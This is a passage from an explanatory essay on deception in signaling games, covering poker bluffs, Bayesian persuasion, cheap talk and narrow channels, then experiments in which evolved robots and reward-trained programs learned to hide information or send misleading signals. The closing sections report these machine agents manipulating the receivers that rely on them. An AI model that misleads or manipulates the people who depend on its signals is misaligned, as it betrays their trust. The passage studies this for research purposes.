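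These simulations had no mutation or random drift, and they compared the handicap equilibrium with only one alternative. But other work suggests the same conclusion. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* found that full honesty was unlikely to emerge in Spence's education game and that partly informative mixtures were important. *Communication without common interest* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2020) found in a laboratory experiment that people can communicate partially when a signal costs too little to align their interests. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* concluded in 1993 that real signals would almost never be perfectly honest.

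A hybrid equilibrium needs only a one-bit signal and a small signaling cost. It may be common in nature but hard to recognize, because a mixture of honest and dishonest senders can look like an honest signal with random errors. Kane and Zollman report that Bergstrom and colleagues suggested looking for variation among both young and parents, with some healthy young begging while others stay silent, and some parents responding while others ignore them.

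## Whether a narrower channel leaves less room for deception

A one-bit signal is enough for a healthy child to beg at a hybrid equilibrium or for a mantis shrimp to bluff. Still, a lamp that can only flash blue or green can't invent a detailed story as a person can, so it seems natural to think that a sender with fewer signals can deceive less. This is certainly true of a sender that produces the same signal in every state, because it can't change the receiver's probabilities at all. For senders that can vary their signals, four models from game theory give less reason to expect that having fewer signals limits deception.

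### A bluff in one bit

In a simple version of poker, a sender and a receiver each put 1 chip into the pot. The sender draws a hand that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the sender sees it. A strong hand beats the receiver's hand, and a weak one loses to it. The sender can bet 1 more chip or check (decline to bet). If the sender checks, the better hand wins the pot. If the sender bets, the receiver can either fold and give up the pot or call by matching the bet, in which case the better hand wins all the chips. Bet and check are the only two signals, so the channel is one bit wide.

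An honest sender bets every strong hand and checks every weak one. Its average take, not counting the chip it put in at the start, depends on how the receiver reacts to a bet:

| | Receiver always folds | Receiver always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sender bets only strong hands | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sender bets every hand | 2 | 1 |

The receiver should fold to every bet from an honest sender and call every bet from a sender that bets every hand. Either way, the sender's average take is 1. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* gives the general solution, in which both players mix their strategies. With these stakes, the sender bets every strong hand and a third of the weak ones, and the receiver calls two-thirds of the time, which raises the sender's average take to 4/3.

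Neither player can gain by changing strategy. In every 120 hands, the sender bets on all 60 strong hands and bluffs on 20 of the 60 weak ones. A receiver that calls wins 3 chips a quarter of the time and loses 1 chip otherwise, so on average it breaks even, just as it would by folding. The sender also breaks even on its bluffs, because it wins 2 chips when the receiver folds and loses 1 when the receiver calls, and the receiver calls twice as often as it folds.

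When the sender bets a weak hand, the receiver's probability that the hand is weak drops from 1/2 to 1/4. There are only two states, so every measure of accuracy counts this as misleading. The receiver is misled even though it knows exactly how often the sender bluffs, because it can't tell which bets are bluffs.

A bluff earns the sender nothing on average, the same as checking a weak hand, but bluffing raises what strong hands earn. If the sender never bluffed, the receiver would always fold, and a strong hand would earn 2 chips. When the sender sometimes bluffs, the receiver often calls, and a strong hand earns 8/3 chips. Poker slides from MIT OpenCourseWare advise players to maximize the value of their entire set of hands instead of the current one. Someone trying to identify functional deception from the payoffs of individual bluffs alone would find no benefit to explain why they persist.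 Fallis and Lewis allow for such cases by also comparing whole strategies, and the strategy that includes bluffs earns more than the honest one.

A wider channel may not let the sender bluff more profitably. Ferguson and Ferguson describe an unpublished 1976 analysis by the mathematician Cutler, in which the sender can bet any amount up to a maximum. Even with this many signals available, the sender should use only two, checking and betting the maximum. If the size of the bet varied with the hand, the receiver could learn about the hand from the size.

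The size of the maximum matters much more than the number of permitted bets:

| Largest bet | Weak hands the sender bets | Bets the receiver calls | Sender's average take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 83% | 17% | 1.83 |

The sender uses one bit in every row. When more is at stake, the receiver needs a higher chance of winning to justify calling, so the sender can bluff more often.

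Unlike a flash of light, a bet puts the sender's own chips at risk. If players could claim a strong hand without risking anything, they would do so with every weak hand too, and the receiver would ignore the claim. The risk deters players from betting on some weak hands, which makes a bet informative enough for a bluff to work. Sobel calls a bet an indirect statement about the quality of a hand and notes that natural language doesn't constrain it, so a player can bluff without lying.

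### An honest report that misleads

A sender that can't lie can also mislead with one bit. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides in advance how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result truthfully.

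With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always finds the truth leads her to convict 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always reports "guilty" for guilty defendants but also does so for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Report of "guilty" | Report of "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
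| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

After a report of "guilty", the probability of guilt is 1/2, just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge convicts 30 innocent defendants. In each of these cases, the prosecutor's report lowers her estimate of the probability that the defendant is innocent from 70 to 50 percent. These reports mislead her by Fallis and Lewis's test, and the prosecutor chose the investigation because it would produce them. They therefore fit the definition of functional deception, even though he reports every result truthfully.

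Yet the judge's probabilities are correct on average. She assigns a probability of guilt of 1/2 to defendants in a group where half are guilty, and 0 to those in a group where nobody is. Weighted by the size of the groups, her probabilities average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the true share of guilty defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the only restriction on how a signal can change a rational receiver's probabilities is that their average must stay the same. The signal even makes the judge's probabilities more accurate overall, improving their average Brier score from 0.42 to 0.30.

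The prosecutor can still influence the judge because she switches from acquitting to convicting when her probability of guilt reaches 1/2. Raising that probability from 0.3 to 0.5 gains him a conviction, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0 loses him nothing, since she would have acquitted anyway. If she instead imposed a fine proportional to the probability of guilt, no investigation could raise the average fine, because none can change the average probability.

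All this information does not improve her decisions. Without an investigation, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With it, she is still right 70 times, but her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people.

A more detailed report would not help the prosecutor. Suppose he could grade the evidence from 1 to 10, and the judge convicted at grades 8, 9 and 10. At least half the defendants at each of those grades are guilty, so at least half are guilty across all three. If he reported "convict" for those three grades and "acquit" for the rest, the judge would make the same decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in general that a sender can achieve the same results with signals that only recommend an action as with any other set of signals. A sender therefore needs no more signals than the receiver has actions, and this prosecutor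 needs only two, which fit in one bit.

A stricter judge would limit the prosecutor much more. If she required a 90 percent probability of guilt, he could get at most a third of defendants convicted (0.3/0.9), and she would convict only about 3 innocent people for every 100 defendants.

The result depends on the prosecutor's commitment to report what he finds. If he could choose the report after seeing the evidence, he would always report "guilty", and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. A sender whose behavior is fixed before it observes the state is more like the prosecutor than a sender that can adjust to each case. The lookout exploits the forager in the same way when hawks are nearby a quarter of the time and it gives false alarms on just under a third of clear occasions. Without a commitment, however, it would gain by giving even more false alarms.

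### Signals that conflict leaves unused

Both of these senders had a receiver with two possible actions, so two signals were enough. A wider channel might leave more room for deception when the receiver can fine-tune its response. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies that case for cheap talk.

Suppose the lookout now observes the level of danger, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The forager chooses a level of caution on the same scale and does best when it matches the danger. The lookout prefers slightly more caution, because a cautious forager leaves the lookout more food. If the danger is *x* and the caution is *y*, the forager loses (*y* − *x*)² and the lookout loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)², where *b* is the lookout's bias, here 1/20.

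The lookout can't credibly report the exact level of danger. If the forager believed exact reports, the lookout would add 0.05 to each one. If the forager then subtracted 0.05, the lookout would have a reason to add 0.10, and so on. Sobel and Crawford show that a sender in this position divides the scale into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains the true value.

The intervals follow from the position of the boundaries. A forager that learns only the interval chooses the caution at its midpoint. At a boundary between two intervals, the lookout must be indifferent between the two signals, since otherwise it would use one of them on both sides of the boundary. Its preferred caution there must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1, this requires

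aᵢ + b = ½ [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2],

which rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one before by 4*b*, or 0.2. With *N* intervals, the first must have a length of 1/*N* − 2*b*(*N* − 1) for the lengths to total 1. With three intervals, the first length is 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.133, and the others are about 0.333 and 0.533, so the cuts fall near 0.13 and 0.47. With four intervals, the first length would be 0.25 − 0.3, which is negative, so three is the maximum.

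The intervals are short where danger is low and long where it is high. A lookout that wants to exaggerate is more believable when it reports low danger, and the length of the top interval discourages it from overusing the top signal. At a danger of 0.4, for example, the lookout would like the forager's caution to be 0.45. The middle signal produces a caution of 0.30 and the top signal 0.73, so the lookout prefers the middle one, which is lower than it would like but closer to 0.45.

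The maximum number of intervals depends on the conflict of interest:

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 4.46 |

If the lookout had an eight-bit channel with 256 signals and a bias of 0.05, it could convey only three levels of danger at equilibrium. It could use the other signals only as synonyms, which would add no information. Cutting the channel from 256 signals to three would therefore change nothing. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem, which states that there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of levels, down to a single level that conveys nothing.

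Cutting the number of signals below three harms both sides. The forager's average squared error rises from 0.016 with three signals to 0.023 with two and 0.083 with no communication. The lookout's average loss is always 0.0025 more than the forager's, so it too would prefer to keep all three signals.

None of this necessarily involves deception. Sobel shows that the sender can produce every equilibrium outcome in this model without sending a message that is deceptive by his definition. Each signal truthfully rules out part of the scale without showing where in the remaining part the true value lies.

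But the forager can still be worse off in particular cases. If the danger is 0.15, the lookout sends the middle signal and the forager chooses 0.30, although the lowest signal would have led it to choose 0.07, which is closer to the truth. Sobel calls such messages damaging. In some states the forager would do better with no signal. If the danger is 0.5, it would choose exactly 0.5 without a signal, but the top signal moves it to 0.73. For danger levels between 0.40 and 0.62, more than a fifth of the scale, the forager makes a worse choice with the signal than without it. Sobel notes that when states have a natural order, one could define deception by how far beliefs are from the true state. Such a definition might count some of these signals as deceptive.

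The intervals also describe behavior only at equilibrium. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Advantage* that a sender trained by reward never settles on these intervals when its interests conflict with the receiver's. In their simulations, the sender's constantly changing code was more informative than any equilibrium.

### When a missing signal creates the deception

In the games so far, narrowing the channel either made no difference or lowered both sides' payoffs. Fallis and Lewis describe a game, their Game 3, in which it also gives one type of sender a reason to mislead. The senders are again terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic females, all equally common, and the males choose where to mate. The female's payoff comes first:

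| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Amphibious | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

With three signals, each type can have its own. The male then always goes to the right place and both sides earn 10, the most the game offers, so no female has a reason to mislead him.

Now suppose the females have only two signals, perhaps because they haven't yet evolved a third. Terrestrial females send A, and the other two types share B. A male that receives B gets an average of 6 on the beach or 5 in the water, so he goes to the beach. That suits the aquatic females, but an amphibious female gets only 2. If she sends A instead, the male mistakes her for a terrestrial female and goes to dry land, where she gets 5 and he gets 0.

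Because a payoff of 5 is higher than a payoff of 2, the replicator equation makes A more common among amphibious females. Once they send it two-sevenths of the time, a male that receives A assigns a probability of 7/9 to terrestrial and 2/9 to amphibious. When the sender is amphibious, A is misleading because it lowers the probability of her true type from 1/3 to 2/9. Selection is making A more common among these females, which is the clearest sign that the misleading isn't an accident. The male can't do better by responding differently, since choosing dry land still earns him about 7.8 on average after A.

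The amphibious female doesn't benefit by Skyrms's comparison, because she earns 5 but would have earned 10 if the male had known her type. Fallis and Lewis take this as evidence that Skyrms's definition of deception is too narrow. The female would gladly tell the male her type, but no signal lets her, so misleading him is her best remaining option.

The deception ends as A spreads among amphibious females and males come to expect it. Once more than half of these females send A, the signal raises the probability of their true type above 1/3, and the logarithmic measure no longer counts it as misleading. The Brier measure counts it as misleading until about 73 percent send it. Eventually all amphibious females send A, and males can no longer tell two of the types apart, though they aren't misled about either. The males are still worse off than when amphibious females shared B. Their average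 payoff has fallen from 7.3 to 6.7, while the females' has risen from 7.3 to 8.3.

It also matters which types share a signal. If terrestrial and aquatic females had shared B from the start, with A reserved for amphibious females, no female would have been tempted to deceive. Males would go to the water after A and to the beach after B. A terrestrial female would earn 2 by sending B but 0 by sending A, so she would stay honest. In this game, then, narrowing the channel makes deception possible but not inevitable, depending on which code evolves.

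A third signal might not solve the problem immediately either. Fallis and Lewis point out that a completely new signal has no meaning for the males, so it wouldn't change their probabilities. They would go to the beach, and the female would earn 2, less than she gets by misleading them. Receivers would first have to learn what the new signal indicates.

Game 3 refutes the general claim that fewer signals mean less deception. If the male had full information, both parties would agree completely about what he should do, so their conflict arises only because the channel is too narrow to convey that information. The game is an artificial example, and it doesn't show how often this happens in nature.

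### Sharing a narrow channel

If a narrow channel can force a sender to choose between bad options, some signals that look deceptive may be reasonable compromises. Martínez argues for this with rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to calculate how much information (the rate) a channel must carry to keep errors (the distortion) below a given level. A recording engineer, for example, might accept some distortion to send music over a slower connection.

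Martínez treats sender and receiver as jointly building a channel that turns states into actions. Each has its own measure of distortion, which scales linearly from 0 for the best payoff in the game to 1 for the worst. Martínez then asks which combinations of average distortion the two can reach together, and at what rate.

He applies this to the game that Fallis and Lewis call Game 1, where terrestrial and amphibious females want to go to the beach, but males would rather take them to dry land and the water respectively. Two of its equilibria lie at opposite ends of the best reachable combinations:

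| Types that share a signal | Female's distortion | Male's distortion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial and amphibious | 0 | 0.133 | 0.92 bits |
| Amphibious and aquatic | 0.533 | 0 | 0.92 bits |

In the first equilibrium, males go to the beach whenever they receive the shared signal, and females always get what they want. In the second, males go to the water after the shared signal and to dry land after the other one. Males then always get what they want, and a terrestrial or amphibious female cannot bring them to the beach.

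The two channels carry the same amount of information but draw different distinctions, and this difference determines who benefits. Martínez concludes that if the female manipulates the male in the first equilibrium, the male manipulates the female in the second. Each has power over the other, because she chooses what to reveal and he chooses which actions to take.

A compromise halfway between these equilibria gives each side half the larger of its two distortions, 0.267 for the female and 0.067 for the male. An engineer trying to be fair to both might well choose it. Terrestrial females go to the beach 70 percent of the time and to dry land otherwise. Amphibious females go to the beach 30 percent of the time and to the water otherwise, and aquatic females always go to the water.

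In one arrangement, each female sends a signal that corresponds to a place, and the male goes there. A male that receives the beach signal assigns a probability of 0.7 to the female being terrestrial and 0.3 to her being amphibious. If she is amphibious, the probability he assigns to her true type has fallen from 1/3 to 0.3, and the Brier score has worsened by 0.31. The signal is misleading by Skyrms's test and by Fallis and Lewis's, and it benefits the female. Martínez objects that it would be odd to accuse her of manipulation when the arrangement is as fair as possible.

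The pair could reach the same compromise without any misleading signal if each female revealed her type and the male then chose the places in the agreed proportions. But her signals would have to carry the full 1.58 bits, more than twice the 0.74 or so that they carry in the version with misleading signals.

Martínez acknowledges that the compromise has a serious weakness, because none of the fair arrangements between the two ends is an equilibrium. A terrestrial female gains by sending the beach signal every time, and if females revealed their types instead, males would gain by never going to the beach. Selection acting separately on females and males would therefore break the arrangement. Martínez's argument shows that a misleading signal doesn't always indicate exploitation, but it gives little reason to expect that misleading signals in nature are usually part of a fair bargain.

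Zack Davis, who also wrote about the fireflies, accepts much of this analysis in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*. He agrees that a simple signaling game doesn't distinguish a statement from a command. His example is a health agency that advises the public against masks during a shortage so that doctors can have them. The advice seems dishonest as a statement about how to avoid disease, but it may simply be an effective way of linking the state of the world to people's actions.

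Davis nevertheless thinks that a signal can be objectively wrong. He distinguishes maps optimized to reflect the territory from maps optimized to control other people's decisions. The distinction is hard to apply to a code that does both, as most codes do when interests partly conflict. But it shifts attention from the individual signal to the process that produced it.

Commenters on Martínez's essay also objected that the agency would lose credibility and the public might ignore its next recommendation. Another commenter argued that most senders use a code in ways that help receivers who trust it, but a few exploit that trust, and receivers can't easily tell the two groups apart. Martínez's model has one sender and one receiver with fixed payoffs, so it leaves out both future interactions and the honest senders on whom deceptive ones depend.

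Game 3 suggests a more practical way to separate the two cases. If the sender stops misleading receivers once they have learned an additional signal, the narrow channel was the cause. If the sender continues, as the poker player would with any number of permitted bets, the cause is a conflict of interest that more signals won't remove.

### What the width limits

A sender with *n* signals can distinguish at most *n* cases at a time, so it can lead a receiver with a fixed rule to at most *n* different actions. Suppose a forager has found 1,000 mushrooms and can eat just one. One of them is deadly, and only the lookout knows which. To poison the forager, the lookout would have to single out that mushroom, which takes about 10 bits, and a single blue or green flash carries at most one.

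But suppose the forager has learned that green means safe, and it picks up the deadly mushroom and waits for the lamp. A single green flash now leads it to eat the mushroom and die. The flash conveys no more than before, but the forager has narrowed its own choice to two actions, one of which is fatal. The harm depends on how the forager responds to green, and limiting the number of colors doesn't change that.

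The limit on distinctions also applies only to a single signal. Ten flashes in a row can form 1,024 patterns, enough to identify any of the 1,000 mushrooms if the forager has learned the code. With twenty yes-or-no answers, a receiver can distinguish more than a million possibilities, whether the answers come from one sender or several.

Repeated signals can also increase the gain from bluffing. Ferguson and Ferguson extend their poker game to several rounds of betting in which the sender's hand stays the same and the receiver doesn't see it until the end. If each bet is 1 chip and the other stakes are as before, the results are:

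| Rounds of betting | Weak hands the sender bets in the first round | Sender's average take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 83% | 1.83 |
| 4 | 100% | 2.00 |

Only part of the increase comes from the larger total at stake. A single bet of 4 chips would earn the sender 1.67 on average, while four separate bets of 1 chip earn it 2, the entire pot. Repetition can help the receiver if it learns after each signal whether the sender was honest, because it can then stop trusting a dishonest sender. In this game, the receiver learns nothing until it has called the last bet. With four possible rounds of betting, it does best to fold at the first bet, even though the sender's hand is weak half the times it makes that bet.

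## Experiments in which machines evolved or learned misleading signals

In experiments with robots or computer programs, researchers can start from random behavior, set how far the agents' interests conflict, and record every signal, whereas they cannot rerun the evolution of a natural signal such as the firefly's flash. These experiments test whether conflicts like those in the game-theoretic models lead to misleading signals in practice. Robots also move around and take up space, which can reveal information that their signals do not. The models mostly leave this out.

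### Ten robots with one blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put simulated robots in groups of ten in a square arena three meters wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each, which was gray for food and black for poison. In a one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

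Each robot had two tracks, a camera with a 360-degree view and a ring that could light up blue. A small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs controlled the robot. Two inputs registered contact with food and poison, and the other eight measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third switched the blue light on or off. The robot's genome consisted of the strengths of the network's 30 connections. The network's only memory was of contact with food or poison, which faded by half in about 0.7 seconds, so a robot couldn't produce or recognize a pattern of flashes.

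Robots were not penalized for lighting up, but doing so near food could still harm them by attracting competitors. Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away from the food.

The experiment began with 100 groups of robots with random genomes and ran for 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues varied whether the robots in a group were clones or unrelated, and whether selection favored the best 20 percent of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20 percent of groups. They ran 20 replicates of each combination and compared them with replicates in which the lights didn't work.

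| Robots in a group | Selection favors | Foraging, compared with robots without lights |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | The best groups | Better |
| Clones | The best individuals | Better |
| Unrelated | The best groups | Better |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Worse |

A robot that attracts its clones to the food helps copies of its own genome, and one that attracts unrelated group members still benefits if selection acts on the group as a whole. The last treatment is the only one in which a robot gains nothing by sharing the food.

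When selection favored the best groups of clones, the robots evolved to light up near the food in 12 replicates and near the poison in the other eight. They approached blue light in all 12 food-signaling replicates and avoided it in seven of the other eight. Both arrangements work, like the two hawk codes, but here food signalers did better, scoring 259.6 on average against 197.0 for poison signalers, probably because a robot can keep signaling while it feeds. Even so, none of these replicates switched codes in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signal or its response would have disrupted the existing code.

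In every replicate, unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved to emit blue light mostly when they were far from the food, which Floreano and colleagues call a deceptive strategy. The other robots still tended to approach blue light in 17 of the 20 replicates, although one would expect them to avoid it or at least ignore it.

All four treatments used the same arena, network and light, so the difference must come from relatedness and selection. This is strong evidence that a conflict of interest can turn a simple, honest signal into an unhelpful one, but it does not yet explain why the receivers kept responding.

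### How an accidental cue came under selection

Floreano and colleagues propose that the robots first evolved to approach blue light because it was a cue to the food's location. At first, the robots lit up at random wherever they were. Selection soon favored robots that found the food and stayed there, so most of the robots, and therefore most of the blue light, were near the food. Robots that approached blue light found the food sooner, and this response spread. A robot that lit up at the food then attracted competitors, so selection could favor robots that stayed dark there and lit up elsewhere.

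Two observations support this account. When Floreano and colleagues forced robots to light up at random, the robots evolved to approach blue light. In the original experiment, the attraction to blue light weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if selection were slowly favoring robots that relied less on it as a signal.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the process generation by generation with nearly the same robots, all of them unrelated and competing as individuals. To measure how much the blue light revealed about the food, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to darkest and recorded how often the food lay in each rank. If *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of those four shares, the information in the light is

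*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4.

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the four ranks, and 1 if it is always in the same rank. For example, the index would be 0.12 if the brightest quarter contained the food 52 percent of the time and each of the others contained it 16 percent of the time.

When the robots had to light up at random half the time, the light was brighter near the food from the third generation on, and the robots were reliably attracted to it after the ninth. When their use of the light could evolve, the information in the light rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, then fell steeply until generation 46 as the robots lit up less often, especially near the food. Their attraction to the light kept rising until about generation 36 before it declined too. So for about 20 generations, the robots became more responsive to the signal while it was becoming less informative.

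### Why the robots never hid the food completely

The information in the light never fell to zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to it until the experiment ended at generation 500. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. A robot that lights up at the food quickly loses its place if every competitor follows blue light, but it loses almost nothing if they barely respond, so selection hardly acts against it. Mutations keep producing such robots, and the population settles at the point where selection removes them as fast as they arise.

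The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots responded more to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 replicates. In another test, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. As the explanation predicts, robots at the food lit up less often, 8 percent rather than 12 percent of the time, but the information in the light did not fall.

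It stayed the same because the robots had also become better at finding food, so more of them gathered around the food and made up for the dimmer signal. A robot can switch off its light, but any light it does show comes from wherever it is, and successful robots are usually at the food. The robots' movements therefore revealed information that an on-off light can't carry by itself.

Weak selection also allowed very different strategies to persist in the same population. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of the robots never lit up at the food, but 11.2 percent lit up more than half the time they were there. About a third (32.6 percent) avoided blue light, while 36.1 percent were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. A hybrid equilibrium would look much the same, but its strategies do equally well. The robots' mixture persists partly because selection is too weak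 to remove the worse strategies.

### Hiding the food or faking it

A robot that stays dark at the food withholds information, while one that lights up elsewhere may mislead, because its light gives a receiver evidence that the food is in that direction. Both behaviors occurred, so the question is how much each contributed and whether selection favored the false lights because they misled.

Suppose that eight robots are at the food and light up 12 percent of the time, while the other two are elsewhere and light up half the time. On average, about one light is then on at the food and one elsewhere. The disc under the food covers only 2.4 percent of the arena, so a light with an even chance of marking the food is still a useful guide. Some lights mislead, but a robot that ignored all blue light would probably find food more slowly, which would explain why receivers stayed attracted to the light.

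It is less clear that the false lights evolved to mislead. Mitri and colleagues report that robots lit up less often overall and that the drop was largest at the food. If luring competitors to the wrong place had helped robots a lot, they would probably have come to light up more often away from the food than they did at the start. Instead, most of the change came from hiding the food's location. Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), which covers both experiments, accordingly describes the unrelated robots as evolving to suppress accidental cues.

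The best evidence for deception is that groups with lights did worse than groups without them. Mitri's thesis calls a signal deceptive if receivers do worse than they would have without perceiving it, and merely unreliable if they do worse than they would have with a random signal. The 2007 comparison seems to meet the standard for deception. But the groups without lights had evolved separately for 500 generations, so they may have differed in other ways. Lights can also lower a group's average score by drawing too many robots to the food, even when they mark it correctly. A cleaner test would be to make the evolved robots blind to blue light and see whether they found more food.

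On the available evidence, the robots mostly evolved to withhold their light. They also produced some misleading lights, which may or may not qualify as functional deception. Receivers had learned to follow lights because lights had marked the food, so every robot that hid its light at the food made the remaining lights a less reliable sign of it.

### Two programs that learn to talk

The same kind of conflict can arise between programs trained by reward. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained two such programs to play Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants the receiver to choose a somewhat higher number than the true state. The sender observed one of six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and sent one of six messages. The receiver then chose one of eleven actions.

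Each program keeps a table of how well each choice has worked. After each round, it moves the entry for its choice a tenth of the way toward the payoff it received. It usually picks the choice with the highest entry but sometimes tries others, less often as training goes on. Neither program stores past rounds or models the other program. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, from 0 to 0.5.

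The programs almost always settled on an equilibrium or very close to one, and the messages carried less information as the bias grew. The sender typically grouped neighboring states under the same message, much as the Crawford-Sobel model predicts. A fully informative code is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, because a sender that reports the truth misses its preferred action by the bias *b*, and one that claims the next higher state misses it by 0.2 − *b*, so lying helps only if *b* is more than 0.1. But the programs learned a fully informative code only when the bias was close to zero. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best one. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling.

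Changing the number of messages had the effects expected from the theory. With nine messages for six states, the sender learned to avoid the redundant ones, and the results were much the same. With only three, the programs tended to reach the most informative code that three messages allow. When the best code needed no more than three messages, the smaller vocabulary led to the same outcome with less noisy learning.

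Most of these results show withholding, as in the original model, and the receiver does better on average than it would without messages.

In one variant, however, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver got a lower average payoff than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better than it would have without communication. This could not happen to a receiver that responded optimally, because it could always ignore the sender. Condorelli and Furlan write that the sender "seems able to manipulate the receiver" and admit that they have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that ties between the receiver's best actions are involved. This is the closest result to exploitation in their simulations, but it is unclear whether misleading messages caused it, because the mechanism is unknown.

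### A sender that keeps exaggerating

The outcome is different if only the sender learns by trial and error. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the receiver always responds optimally to the sender's current rule. This setup is meant to resemble something like a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts, who adapt to the advice faster than the platform changes it. The sender uses a table of estimated payoffs similar to Condorelli and Furlan's, but it never entirely stops experimenting. There are 21 states, 0.05 apart, and the sender's bias is either 0.1 or 0.2.

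Calvano and colleagues prove that if the bias is more than half the distance between neighboring states, here 0.025, learning cannot settle on any equilibrium. In their simulations, the sender used the same message for the highest states. It nearly revealed each lower state, but its code kept changing in a pattern they call an escalator.

With a bias of 0.1, for example, a sender that observes 0.30 does best if the receiver chooses 0.40. If another message reliably indicates 0.40, the sender learns to use that one instead. The receiver then responds to it with a lower number, so a sender that observes 0.40 does better with a message that indicates a higher number. The same thing happens all the way up the scale. Eventually the sender uses the message that once marked the lowest state almost only when it experiments. The receiver gets no information from this message and responds with a number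 near 0.5. The best response for a sender that observes 0.40 is 0.50, so the old message comes back into use with a new meaning, and the cycle continues.

Despite the constant exaggeration, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the ordinary game, because each message still corresponded closely to a few neighboring states.

Whether the exaggeration is deceptive depends on the definition. Suppose the sender has just begun to use the message for 0.40 in one of every ten cases where the state is 0.30. A receiver that gets this message assigns a probability of 10/11 to 0.40 and 1/11 to 0.30. Sobel would count the message as deceptive when the state is 0.30, because the sender's usual message would have revealed the truth. The result of Fallis and Lewis's test depends on the measure of accuracy. The probability of the true state has risen from 1/21 to 1/11, which improves the logarithmic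 score, but the Brier score worsens from 0.95 to 1.65. Training makes the message more common because it raises the receiver's choice, so by the Brier measure this is functional deception.

This is still a mild form of deception, because the receiver chooses about 0.39, which is closer to the truth than the 0.5 it would have chosen without a message. The receiver also adjusts as the exaggeration spreads, so no single exaggeration works for long. It benefits overall because it can always tell how the sender currently uses each message, which people who get advice from an algorithm usually can't do. Calvano and colleagues found the same results when the receiver learns faster than the sender, but they expect communication to become less informative when the receiver learns more slowly.

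Some exaggeration appeared even without bias. A sender that occasionally picks messages at random makes every message slightly less reliable, so the receiver responds cautiously, with numbers closer to the middle. The sender then learns to exaggerate to compensate. The resulting codes still achieved at least 98 percent of the possible benefit, even when the sender began by babbling. Exaggeration alone is therefore not evidence of conflicting interests.

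Condorelli and Furlan's programs settled into stable behavior, but Calvano and colleagues' sender never did. The most likely reason is that Condorelli and Furlan gradually reduced experimentation to zero and had both sides learn at the same speed. When experimentation continues and the receiver reacts at once, the sender repeatedly stands to gain by changing its code.

### A selfish robot in a cooperative team

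According to the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), most research on how neural networks learn to communicate had assumed that they cooperate. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Michael Noukhovitch and his colleagues, varied how much the networks' interests conflicted. The sender and the receiver each had a target on a circle, and a wider angle between the targets meant a greater conflict. The networks communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all at 120 degrees or more.

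These results show that conflict reduces communication, but not that it leads to deception. In most of what the study calls manipulation, the receiver exploits what the sender reveals, rather than the sender misleading the receiver. In one case, an agent learned to withhold information by masking its proposals.

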